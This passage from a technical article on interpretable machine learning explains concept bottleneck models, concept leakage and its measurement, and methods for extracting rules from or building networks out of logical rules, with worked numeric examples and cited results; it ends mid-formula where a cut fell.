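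In a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor g turns an image x into concept scores, and a label predictor f turns these scores into a label. The prediction is f(g(x)), and f receives only the scores. Training requires images that people have annotated with the label y and the true value c_j of every concept.

Joint training adjusts both parts at once. For each training image, the loss is

L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j).

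The first term penalises a wrong label and the second penalises wrong concept scores. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no fixed meaning.

In sequential training, the concept predictor first learns from the concept labels alone, and the label predictor then learns from the concept predictor's scores. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept values and receives predicted scores only once the model is in use, so it never adapts to the concept predictor's mistakes. Joint training allows the most adaptation because the concept scores can also shift to improve label prediction.

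### One prediction, before and after a correction

The label predictor in Koh and colleagues' bird model is a single layer of weighted sums, so a person can redo the model's last step by hand. The example below uses three concepts, two species and invented numbers.

| Concept | Score | Weight for Kentucky warbler | Weight for hooded warbler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Black crown | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
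| Yellow forehead | 0.7 | −2 | 2 |
| Constant | – | 0 | −2 |

The logits are

- Kentucky warbler: 2(0.9) + 2(0.8) − 2(0.7) = 2.0
- Hooded warbler: 2(0.9) + 2(0.8) + 2(0.7) − 2 = 2.8

The model picks the hooded warbler and gives the Kentucky warbler a probability of 0.31. A bird watcher looks at the photograph, finds no yellow on the forehead and changes the score for that attribute from 0.7 to 0. The logits become 3.4 for the Kentucky warbler and 1.4 for the hooded warbler, which raises the Kentucky warbler's probability to 0.88 without retraining the network.

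We can use the same numbers to explain why the bird got one label rather than the other. The underparts and crown terms cancel out, so the difference between the logits is 2 − 4 × (forehead score), which depends only on the forehead.

### The first results on birds and knees

For the bird experiment, Koh and colleagues used 112 of the attributes in CUB, the collection of 200 species. Because the workers' labels were noisy, the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows were labelled "black wings", every crow got that label. The second experiment used 36,369 examples from a study of knee arthritis. Its model predicted ten properties of an X-ray, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and used these to predict a severity grade between 0 and 3.

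The jointly trained bird model mislabelled 19.9% of the test photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard network. The bird models got about 3% of the concept values wrong. When the researchers tried to read the same concepts from the inner layers of a standard network after training, the error was 9%.

They then simulated an expert who replaces predicted concepts with the true values. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error in the grade (the root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts, where one group might be all the wing colours. The independently trained models gained the most because their label predictors had learned from true concept values.

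In one jointly trained X-ray model with a low λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. The reported gains from correction are also optimistic, because the experiments used a simulated expert that never made a mistake instead of real radiologists or bird watchers. Still, these gains were the first good evidence that people might repair a deep network's prediction by editing a few named values.

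### How a score for "black crown" can encode the species

A smaller example helps explain why the corrections failed. Suppose "black crown" is the only concept, and both Kentucky and hooded warblers have one. The true value is 1 for every photograph, so it cannot distinguish the species. Joint training may still produce a concept predictor that outputs 0.98 for Kentucky warblers and 0.96 for hooded warblers. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept accuracy is 100%.

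If the label predictor computes the difference between the two logits as 200 × (score − 0.97), the result is +2 for a Kentucky warbler and −2 for a hooded warbler. The model then labels every bird correctly, with a probability of 0.88. Its explanation for each prediction is "black crown", which doesn't explain the label because both species have a black crown.

This arrangement lowers the total loss. For a hooded warbler, a score of 0.96 instead of 0.98 raises the concept loss from 0.020 to 0.041, but Koh and colleagues weighted the concept loss by λ = 0.01 for birds, which shrinks the increase to 0.0002. The label loss falls from 0.69, the value for an even guess, to 0.13.

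An accurate correction can then make the model's prediction wrong. If a bird watcher confirms that a hooded warbler has a black crown and sets that attribute's score to 1, the difference between the logits rises from −2 to +6, and the model classifies the bird as a Kentucky warbler with a probability above 0.99.

Concept scores can carry information about the label that the concept names do not describe, which researchers call leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates it on artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the label. Models still classified well with soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, but accuracy fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, with hard scores, which are rounded to 0 or 1. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a similar case, in which the concepts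 "4" and "5" help to separate odd from even digits in a dataset that contains no 4s or 5s. According to the same paper, rounding may not remove all leakage. A set of 112 yes-or-no values has far more combinations than there are bird species, so a pattern of small errors could still identify the species.

A widely used measure, set out in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), compares each predicted concept ĉ_j with its true value c_j:

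Leakage_j = max(0, [I(ĉ_j; y) − I(c_j; y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. With two equally common warblers, H(y) is 1 bit. The true crown value removes none of this uncertainty, while the soft score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. Rounding the soft score reduces the leakage to 0.

A low leakage score is a good sign only if the model uses its concepts. Of the four designs compared in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the one with the lowest leakage, 0.0017, predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. The ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523.

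*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another test, which needs no formula. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels were unrelated to the images, and trained the models again. Any accuracy above chance must then come from information that the concept names do not describe.

### A bottleneck the loss never required

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit of the layer to contain all the information about its concept, but does not prevent the unit from containing other information. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly. Narrowing the layer to one number per concept does not prevent this, because one number with enough decimal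 places can encode a great deal of information.

Their remedy is to add a third term to the loss. For a yes-or-no concept, the raw score has a target of +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the new term penalises the squared distance from that target. The model also adds random noise to each score. In the warbler example, the penalty would pull the crown scores of both species towards the same value, and the noise would hide much of any small remaining difference.

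To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties out of the concept list and measured what share of the uncertainty about them the layer still removed. On MPI3D, a set of object images that vary in a few controlled ways, the share was 28.1% for an ordinary concept model and zero for a model with a strong penalty. The penalty cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 25%, so the ordinary model had relied mostly on information outside its concepts. On ordinary photographs, the penalty reduced the share much less, from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.8% to 2.4% on CUB.

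Corrections became more reliable on both photograph collections. In the ordinary models, replacing many concepts with their true values could increase the error. Models with a weak or medium penalty benefited most from corrections, especially when the simulated expert replaced only some of the concepts.

A strict bottleneck is a poor choice when the concept list leaves out things the label depends on. Some designers therefore add a side channel that bypasses the named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such a channel as a direct route for leakage, but notes that models built with one can lose much of their accuracy without it.

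### What the bird scores respond to

Leakage measures do not show which part of a photograph produced a score. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, investigated this for the standard bird experiment. They first trained classifiers only on the attributes that workers had recorded for each photograph, without the image. The best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas published concept models exceed 70%. The attribute labels are noisy, and a network may detect differences of degree that yes-or-no labels omit, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit. But a gap this wide means much of the concept models' accuracy comes from something other than the recorded attributes.

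The majority vote is part of the reason, because it gives all photographs of a species identical concept labels, even when the tail is out of view or the female has different colours. These labels agree with the individual records for only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A network could therefore recognise the species, look up its typical attributes and reach 100% concept accuracy without detecting any of them. The 3% concept error that Koh and colleagues reported may thus partly reflect species recognition, and a concept predictor that followed the visible evidence in each photograph would have done worse on their test.

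Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the image each score could depend on. When scores could draw on the whole bird, a simple classifier recovered the species from them 72% of the time. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, this fell to 43%, close to what the true attributes support. The patches were still often in the wrong place. For models trained on the majority-vote labels, the strongest response to a head concept was near the head in 80% of cases, but the strongest response to a body concept was near the right part in only 18%. The head identifies the species well, so the models had come to use it in place of the rest of the bird. Training on the individual records raised the result for body concepts to 46%.

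They also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. In a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, blurring lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone reading the scores could hardly have told that the body part was blurred, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

The problem also occurs beyond birds. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested five designs on CUB and two collections of objects with labelled parts. Their measures included the share of a concept's heat map that falls inside the outline of the correct part. They also measured purity, which is whether one predicted concept matches a true concept clearly better than the next-best one does. They found weak localisation throughout, even in models with high concept and label accuracy.

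### Concepts without hand labelling

Few datasets come with 112 labels per image, so most recent systems obtain their concepts automatically. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, separates the choice of which concepts to use from the choice of how to detect them in an image, two decisions that earlier work had often merged.

Developers can give a language model the class names and ask it to list typical features of each class. A vision-language model can then detect these features in photographs, so nobody has to label them by hand. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, converts images and text into vectors and is trained to place a picture close to its caption. The score for a feature such as "black crown" is the similarity between the photograph's vector and the phrase's vector.

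Other developers reverse the order, using a sparse autoencoder to find the concepts before naming them. This is a network that learns to express another network's internal values as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. A person or another model then names the features by examining the images that activate them.

Concept lists generated by language models can be long and odd. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks more than 300 concepts by relevance and redundancy. The lower end of the ranking includes "color: is green" twice in a row and "price: is cheap", which no photograph shows directly.

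A score named after an attribute may not detect that attribute reliably. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) checked CLIP's similarity scores against the recorded bird attributes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, CLIP scored between 0.54 and 0.57, while a predictor trained on the attribute labels scored between 0.86 and 0.88. Species predictions based on CLIP's scores were still about as accurate as those based on the trained predictor.

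### Accurate predictions from Roman law

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested extreme cases of this in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. They replaced the models' concepts with random strings of letters in one test and with the vocabulary of a Wikipedia article on Roman law in another. Both kinds of model correctly classified more than 85% of the images in ImageNet100, a set of 100 everyday categories.

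This happens because the layers are linear. Many recent systems compute the concept scores as W_c v and the logits as W_f W_c v, where v is the vector that an image network produces and W_c and W_f are tables of weights. The product W_f W_c is a single table of weights, W, so the logits equal W v, and the names given to the concepts don't affect the prediction. With enough concepts, the second layer can undo whatever the first one did, and the model behaves like a classifier with no concept layer.

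Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU inside the concept predictor so that the two steps no longer merge. Replacing sensible concepts with random strings then lowered the ImageNet100 model's accuracy by about 25 percentage points, from 85.5% to roughly 60%, when guessing would give 1%. The 85.5% was partly due to using an ordinary classifier as a teacher. A vision-language model assigns a vector even to a nonsense string, and that vector's similarity to a photograph still measures something about the photograph. The ReLU is an improvement because it makes the choice of concepts matter, but it doesn't ensure that each score measures the concept it is named after.

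They also propose a check to run before training. For each image, it applies the softmax function to the 100 highest concept scores and computes the entropy of the resulting probabilities p_k, −Σ p_k ln p_k. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 score the same. On ImageNet100, the average was 3.66 for concepts from a language model, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On the birds, the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for the human-made attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The attributes are plainly relevant to birds, so the more likely problem is that the vision-language model cannot detect them well, as Panousis and Marcos found for CLIP.

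### Counting correct concepts

Concept accuracy hides this weakness. Most of the 312 bird attributes are absent from any one photograph, so a model can score well by answering "no" almost everywhere. Panousis and Marcos count only the concepts a model marks as active and ask what share of them is correct, which they call precision. Their measure, Clarity, combines this with label accuracy and with sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive:

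Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy).

This is a harmonic mean, so one low value pulls the result down even if the others are high. The table shows three of the bird models. The Label-Free model, an influential 2023 design, normally uses concepts from a language model. Here it had to use the CUB attributes, which may put it at a disadvantage.

| Source of concept scores | Species accuracy | Active concepts per photograph (approx.) | Precision | Clarity |
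|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 83.2% | 51 | 15% | 0.33 |
| Label-Free model | 70.1% | 12 | 17% | 0.35 |
| Predictor trained on attribute labels | 77.5% | 11 | 54% | 0.72 |

The most accurate model in the table lists about 51 attributes for each bird, and about eight of them are correct. Yet its conventional concept accuracy is 78.5%.

Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images and asked whether the model had probably classified each image correctly. Average trust in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity (0.97) and with precision alone (0.94), but not with its accuracy. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seem. A model could list correct attributes and earn trust while still basing its label on leaked information, and Clarity detects this only when the listed attributes are wrong.

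### Choosing a smaller set

Discovered features avoid one of these problems, since nobody has to guess in advance which concepts the network can detect. But a dictionary of thousands of features is too large to inspect. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects concepts from it one at a time, using an ordinary classifier as the teacher. In each round, it finds the images on which the small concept model differs most from the teacher, and the regions that affect the teacher's predictions but not yet the concept model's. From the features active in those regions, it adds the one that best accounts for the remaining difference.

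On a set of ten everyday categories, round 11 added a feature for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. On five of six image collections, AnyBottle needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier using the same dictionary, and its accuracy stayed close to the teacher's. The exception was a set of skin lesion images, where the model needed 135 concepts to reach even 90% of its own full accuracy.

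The finished model can also stop early. It adds concepts in the order they were discovered until it is confident enough. It needed two concepts for a photograph of a gorilla and 14 for a difficult one of a polar bear.

In the last step, an automated agent proposes a name for each concept and tests it by generating or editing images, for instance to find out whether the concept responds to colour or to shape. This is practical for a few dozen concepts but not for a whole dictionary. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, and they acknowledge that the method copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognises a category by its usual background, AnyBottle will select a concept for the background, which is not a good reason for the label even if it is named correctly.

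## Extracting rules from a trained network

Rule extraction starts from a trained network and looks for if-then rules that give the same outputs. Concept models instead add a layer of named concepts to the network or rebuild its last step. Extracted rules don't need a concept layer if the inputs already have names, such as age and blood pressure in a table of patient data.

Decompositional methods extract these rules from the network's internals, while pedagogical methods use only its outputs. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle drew this distinction in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) and included a third category, eclectic methods, which combine the two.

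### Reading a single unit

Suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs: yellow underparts (x1), black crown (x2) and black cheek patch (x3). Each has a weight of 2, and the bias is −3, so the unit fires when

2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 − 3 > 0.

The left side is −1 with one feature present, 1 with two and 3 with all three, so the unit fires when at least two of the three features are present.

The simplest decompositional method finds this by testing subsets of the inputs. A single input contributes 2, less than the 3 needed, but any pair contributes 4. This gives three rules: yellow and crown, yellow and cheek patch, or crown and cheek patch. Together they describe the unit exactly, and each is one of its minimal sufficient reasons. But the list grows quickly. A unit that needs any 10 of 20 equally weighted inputs requires 184,756 such rules.

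Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, replaced such lists with M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N conditions are true. The bird unit then needs only one rule, "2 of {yellow, crown, cheek patch}". Their method works on one unit at a time:

1. Group incoming links that have similar weights.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
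3. Remove groups that never decide whether the unit fires.
4. Retrain the biases, with the weights fixed, to repair the damage from the first three steps.
5. Write the unit as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Replace the weights with simple counts, unless this would take more than five rules.

One of their examples is a unit with four links of weight 1.1 and three of weight 6.1. If the threshold is 11, one strong link and all four weak ones reach only 10.5, while two strong links alone reach 12.2. The weak links never affect whether the total reaches the threshold, so step 3 removes them and leaves the rule "2 of 3".

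The method assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. This suits the units with S-shaped activation functions used at the time better than ReLU units, which can take any positive value. The method also assumes that training has not changed what the units stand for. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from biologists' rules before training them, so each unit began with a name, which the hidden units in most networks lack.

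They tested the method on two DNA problems, recognising promoters (the short sequences that initiate a gene's expression) and finding splice junctions (the boundaries of segments that cells cut out). On promoters, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the network. The subset method produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions and was significantly less accurate, because the program had to cut its search short.

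### Fidelity, accuracy and length

Researchers judge extracted rules by three separate measures. For a network f, a rule set R, and N test inputs x_i with true labels y_i:

- Fidelity is the share of inputs for which R(x_i) = f(x_i).
- Accuracy is the share of inputs for which R(x_i) = y_i.
- Length is the number of rules, or the total number of conditions in them.

Suppose a network diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly. A rule set that copies all its answers has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A rule set that diagnoses all 100 patients correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, so it is a better classifier but a worse description of the network. A rule set's length is a rough measure of its readability, but does not measure its fidelity.

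### TREPAN: questioning the network

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik present TREPAN, a pedagogical method that builds a decision tree. The tree classifies an input through a series of tests, and each path from the top to a final label is a rule.

TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's predictions. It then builds a decision tree, starting with a single node that holds all the examples.

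TREPAN needs at least 1,000 examples that would reach a node before it splits that node. Ordinary tree-building methods run short of data near the bottom of the tree, but TREPAN can generate new inputs and label them with the network. It draws a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, and makes sure the input passes all the tests above the node. It then picks the single test that best separates the classes and tries to extend it to an M-of-N test, adding one condition at a time. For instance, "2 of {a, b}" may become "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}".

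The program always expands the node where the tree has most to gain in fidelity:

priority = share of inputs that reach the node × (1 − fidelity at the node).

A node that half the inputs reach, with a fidelity of 80%, has a priority of 0.10. It is expanded before a node that a tenth of the inputs reach, with a fidelity of 50%, which has a priority of 0.05. A branch stops growing when further queries give enough confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it belong to one class. In the experiments, the whole tree also stopped growing once it had 15 tests.

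The table compares TREPAN's trees with the networks and with trees that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
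| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The decision trees TREPAN extracted from trained networks were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree used ten tests, compared with 155 for C4.5's. TREPAN's promoter tree matched the correct answer more often than it matched the network's prediction.

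TREPAN works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. Its weakness is that it draws each feature of its invented inputs separately, so it can combine values that never occur together in real patients. Part of the tree may then describe how the network treats these unrealistic combinations.

### Why depth multiplies the rules

Decompositional methods have to link the rules for each layer to those for the layer below. Suppose one rule describes the output by three conditions on the last hidden layer, and each condition can be met in three ways, each requiring two conditions on the layer below. Substituting them gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules with six conditions each. If the same holds one layer further down, each of the 27 becomes 3⁶ = 729 rules, for a total of 19,683. A third hidden layer brings the total to more than ten billion.

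*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extends an earlier method for networks with one hidden layer to deeper networks. It first fits a decision tree that predicts the output from the activations of the last hidden layer. For each test in that tree, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5", it fits a new tree that predicts the result from the layer before, and it repeats this process back to the inputs. It then merges the rules layer by layer. After each merge, it deletes rules that contradict themselves and conditions that repeat others, which saves a great deal of memory.

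Even so, about 46% of the runs failed, mostly because they exceeded the memory limit of 10,000 megabytes. The networks were small by today's standards. Only four of 21 runs finished for a network that distinguished the handwritten digit 1 from other digits, and in all four the program had first removed inputs that the network did not need.

DeepRED did best on a hand-built network that computes whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on. Given 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, it extracted rules that matched the network perfectly. A decision tree fitted to the network's outputs on the same combinations did no better than guessing on new ones. DeepRED did better because it could use the intermediate results that the network produces as it combines its inputs in stages. But the perfect rule set has 128 rules with eight conditions each, because if-then rules of this kind cannot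 express the function as briefly as a person can in words.

Later researchers tried to reduce the work of extracting rules. *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* retrains the network before extracting rules from it. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) applies M-of-N extraction to one layer at a time. According to *Bern2Edge* (2026), the ECLAIRE method scales better than DeepRED and still produces readable rules. *Symbols and Neurons* reviewed 273 studies that combine deep learning with symbolic explanations and found that work on extraction had levelled off, while designs with built-in logic had multiplied since 2020.

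### Logic programs from image filters

Methods for image networks extract rules about filters, because rules about single pixels would mean little. A filter is a pattern detector that a convolutional network applies across the whole image. Filters in late layers may respond to whole objects, such as beds.

*ERIC* (2020) approximates a network with a logic program whose conditions are active filters. At best, the program was on average 10% less accurate than the network. Longer rules matched the network's behaviour more closely but were harder to read.

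Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, in *NeSyFOLD*, go a step further and put the logic program into the model. They round the output of each filter in the last convolutional layer to 1 (active) or 0 (inactive), and a learning program finds rules that link active filters to classes. These rules then replace all the later layers. They can include exceptions, as in this invented pair:

bedroom(X) ← bed(X) ∧ not exception(X)

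exception(X) ← price_tag(X)

One rule labels an image a bedroom if the "bed" filter is active, unless the program can derive an exception. A second rule makes photographs from a furniture shop an exception. Keeping exceptions separate makes the main rule shorter, because it need not list everything that a bedroom lacks. The program that runs the rules can also print a justification for each prediction.

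Since the rules now compute the label, they describe the last step of the new model exactly, even where that model disagrees with the original network. They don't explain how the pixels activate the "bed" filter. The name "bed" is also a person's interpretation of the filter, and the ERIC paper reports that some filters were much easier to interpret than others.

Rounding discards information, which can reduce accuracy. To limit this loss, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) train the network so that each class depends on few filters, whose outputs are already close to 0 or 1 before rounding (*Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*). This made the rule sets 53% smaller on average and brought their accuracy to within 3% of the original network's. However, the network has to be trained with extraction in mind, so the method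 doesn't suit a model that is already in use.

### Evolving rules to imitate a network

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) return to the pedagogical approach, using a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 candidate rule sets, scores them by how often their predictions match the network's, and recombines and alters them for 200 generations. One version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions.

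They tested it on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, using a small network with two hidden layers. To see how the rules handle unusual patients, they trained on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data and set aside patients with extreme values. The table shows the results for the 80% split and the version that favours short rule sets.

| Data | Typical patients: network / rules | Extreme patients: network / rules | Conditions in the rule set |
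|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% / 94.7% | 75.9% / 92.5% | 1.5 |
| Heart disease | 88.8% / 89.3% | 77.7% / 84.8% | 7.0 |
| Diabetes | 74.9% / 72.4% | 69.2% / 69.8% | 5.8 |

The percentages are accuracies, averaged over ten runs. Without the preference for short rule sets, the rule sets had between 39 and 132 conditions, with little gain in accuracy. Kodavanti and colleagues count conditions rather than rules. They don't report fidelity on the test patients, although the algorithm optimises fidelity.

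The accuracies still limit the possible values of the rules' fidelity, the share of patients on whom they agree with the network. The network classified every typical breast cancer patient correctly, so the rules' fidelity on those patients equals their accuracy, 94.7%. On the extreme patients, the rules' accuracy was 16.6 percentage points higher than the network's, so the two disagreed on at least 16.6% of patients and fidelity was at most 83.4%. Kodavanti and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy as evidence that the rules capture general principles. That may make the rules a better diagnostic tool, but they can't explain the network's mistakes on patients they classify differently. The rules' advantage also depends on how the data are split. With 95% of the breast cancer data used for training, the network scored 98.7% on the extreme patients and the rules 93.0%.

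The researchers also tried extracting rules using random inputs from the same ranges instead of the training data. For heart disease, at the 80% split and without the preference for short rules, accuracy on typical patients fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. They suggest that the rules reproduced the network's behaviour in regions with few training patients, where the network was unreliable. TREPAN also uses invented inputs, so it carries a similar risk.

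### What 95% fidelity can hide

Suppose a network finds a tumour in 50 of 1,000 scans. A rule that always predicts "no tumour" agrees with the network on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%, but it explains none of the 50 findings that patients and doctors will ask about.

Extracted rules can also disagree with the network mostly where the network is wrong. Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity separately for the training examples that their networks classified correctly and incorrectly. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules matched the network on 93% of examples overall, 95% when the network was right and 31% when it was wrong. For promoters, the last two figures were 98% and 10%. The networks made few errors, so the figures for wrong answers rest on few examples. The pattern still makes sense, because a short rule captures the main regularity in the data and misses the quirks that cause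 mistakes. Someone investigating a wrong decision would then find a sensible rule that leads to a different decision.

Matching outputs do not prove matching reasons either, as Rudin's example of the re-arrest model and its race-based stand-in showed.

These objections matter less in some uses than in others. A hospital can run the rules and the network side by side and withhold the explanation whenever the two disagree. Those cases go unexplained, but the staff know which ones they are. Developers can treat a rule as a hypothesis and test it by changing the feature it names and seeing whether the network's output changes. If the rules are accurate enough, they can replace the network, and their fidelity to it no longer matters.

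Some methods can prove that a rule holds for every input it covers, not just on average. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* does this with validity interval analysis, which passes ranges of values through the network. Craven and Shavlik object that Thrun had no way to search for a concise set of such rules.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) calls the mismatch between a trained network and the rules extracted from it irreducible, and instead trains networks whose units are themselves logical formulas. "Irreducible" is too strong, because subset search describes a threshold unit exactly and DeepRED's rules matched its eight-input network perfectly. In both cases, though, exact rules soon become too numerous to read.

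## Networks built out of rules

Some researchers build the network out of rules, so that the rules themselves compute the prediction. This avoids the mismatch between a network and the rules extracted from it, but it makes the network difficult to train. Training depends on calculating how the loss changes when a weight changes slightly, and a rule can't be changed by a small amount.

*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) distinguishes two obstacles to gradient-based training. An AND gate outputs only 0 or 1, so a small change in an earlier weight usually doesn't change the output, and the derivative is zero. The choice between AND and OR is also discrete, so a network can't move from one to the other in small steps.

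### Soft AND, OR and NOT

The usual remedy lets truth values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and replaces the logical operations with smooth formulas:

- NOT a = 1 − a
- a AND b = ab
- a OR b = a + b − ab

At 0 and 1, these formulas agree with ordinary logic. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) interprets values between 0 and 1 as probabilities of independent events, so ab is the probability that both occur. The derivative of ab with respect to a is b, which the training program can use to adjust the network.

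Rounding the values afterwards can change the answer. Take the rule "yellow AND (black crown OR black cheek patch)" and a bird with scores of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45. The soft OR gives 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.2025 = 0.70, and the soft AND gives 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, which counts as a yes. If the scores are rounded first, the bird is yellow but has neither black mark, so the answer is no. Rounding can also turn a no into a yes. A rule that requires all three features, each with a score of 0.7, gives 0.34 in soft form and 1 after rounding.

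Long rules are also hard to train, because the derivative of a soft AND with respect to one condition is the product of all the other conditions' values. With 20 conditions at 0.7, that is 0.7¹⁹, or about 0.001, so training barely changes the rule.

Neuro-fuzzy systems, an older family of models, keep degrees of truth in the finished model, so they need no rounding. A 27-year-old might count as "young" to a degree of 0.92, and training adjusts where "young" begins and ends. The drawback is that readers have to follow degrees instead of yes-or-no answers.

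### Soft decision trees

An ordinary decision tree sends each input left or right at every node. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, send it both ways with different probabilities. The probability of going right at node i is

p_i = σ(β(x · w_i + b_i)),

where x is the input, w_i a set of weights called a filter, b_i a constant, and σ an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the decision sharper. Each leaf stores fixed class probabilities, and the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way.

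The designer chooses the size of the tree, and training then adjusts all the filters and leaves together. A penalty discourages nodes from sending nearly all inputs to one side. Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a blend of the true labels and an ordinary network's predictions, a technique called distillation. A prediction that a digit is probably a 3 but possibly an 8 gives the tree more information than the label "3" alone.

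The tree's final prediction uses only the leaf with the highest path probability, so the explanation is the list of filters on the path to that leaf. Averaging over all leaves was marginally more accurate, but the explanation would then have to include every filter. The chosen path can also follow the less probable branch at a node. For example, if the first node sends an input right with probability 0.6 and the next node splits it evenly, each right-hand leaf has a path probability of 0.30. If the second node on the left sends the input to one leaf with probability 0.9, that leaf has a path probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the tree uses it for the prediction.

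| Task | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained with a network's help | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (depth 8) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four outcomes (depth 8) | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
| Printed letters (depth 9) | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

A tree of depth 8 has up to 256 paths with eight conditions each. On digit images, these conditions can be hard to read because each is a weighted sum of 784 pixels. Frosst and Hinton show one filter low in the tree that separates 3 from 8 by detecting the strokes that would close the 3. Filters near the top have to separate ten digits at once and are harder to put into words. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses a soft tree for decisions about managing bridges, then converts the trained tree into a hard one and prunes it.

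### Training the rounded model directly

*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents the rule-based representation learner (RRL), which rounds during training instead of at the end. RRL's first layer compares each numerical feature with randomly chosen bounds, such as "age > 36". The next layers combine these conditions into rules using AND and OR, and the last layer gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules that hold.

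Training decides which conditions belong to which rule. Each possible link has a weight w_j between 0 and 1, and the soft AND of conditions h_j is

∏_j (1 − w_j(1 − h_j)).

A condition with w_j = 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it doesn't affect the product. To keep long products from stalling training, Wang and colleagues replace a product v with 1/(1 − ln v), which turns 0.001 into 0.13.

The program keeps two copies of the model, a continuous one and one whose link weights it has rounded to 0 or 1. Each training step combines them:

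new θ = θ − η · (∂L/∂Ȳ) · (∂Ŷ/∂θ).

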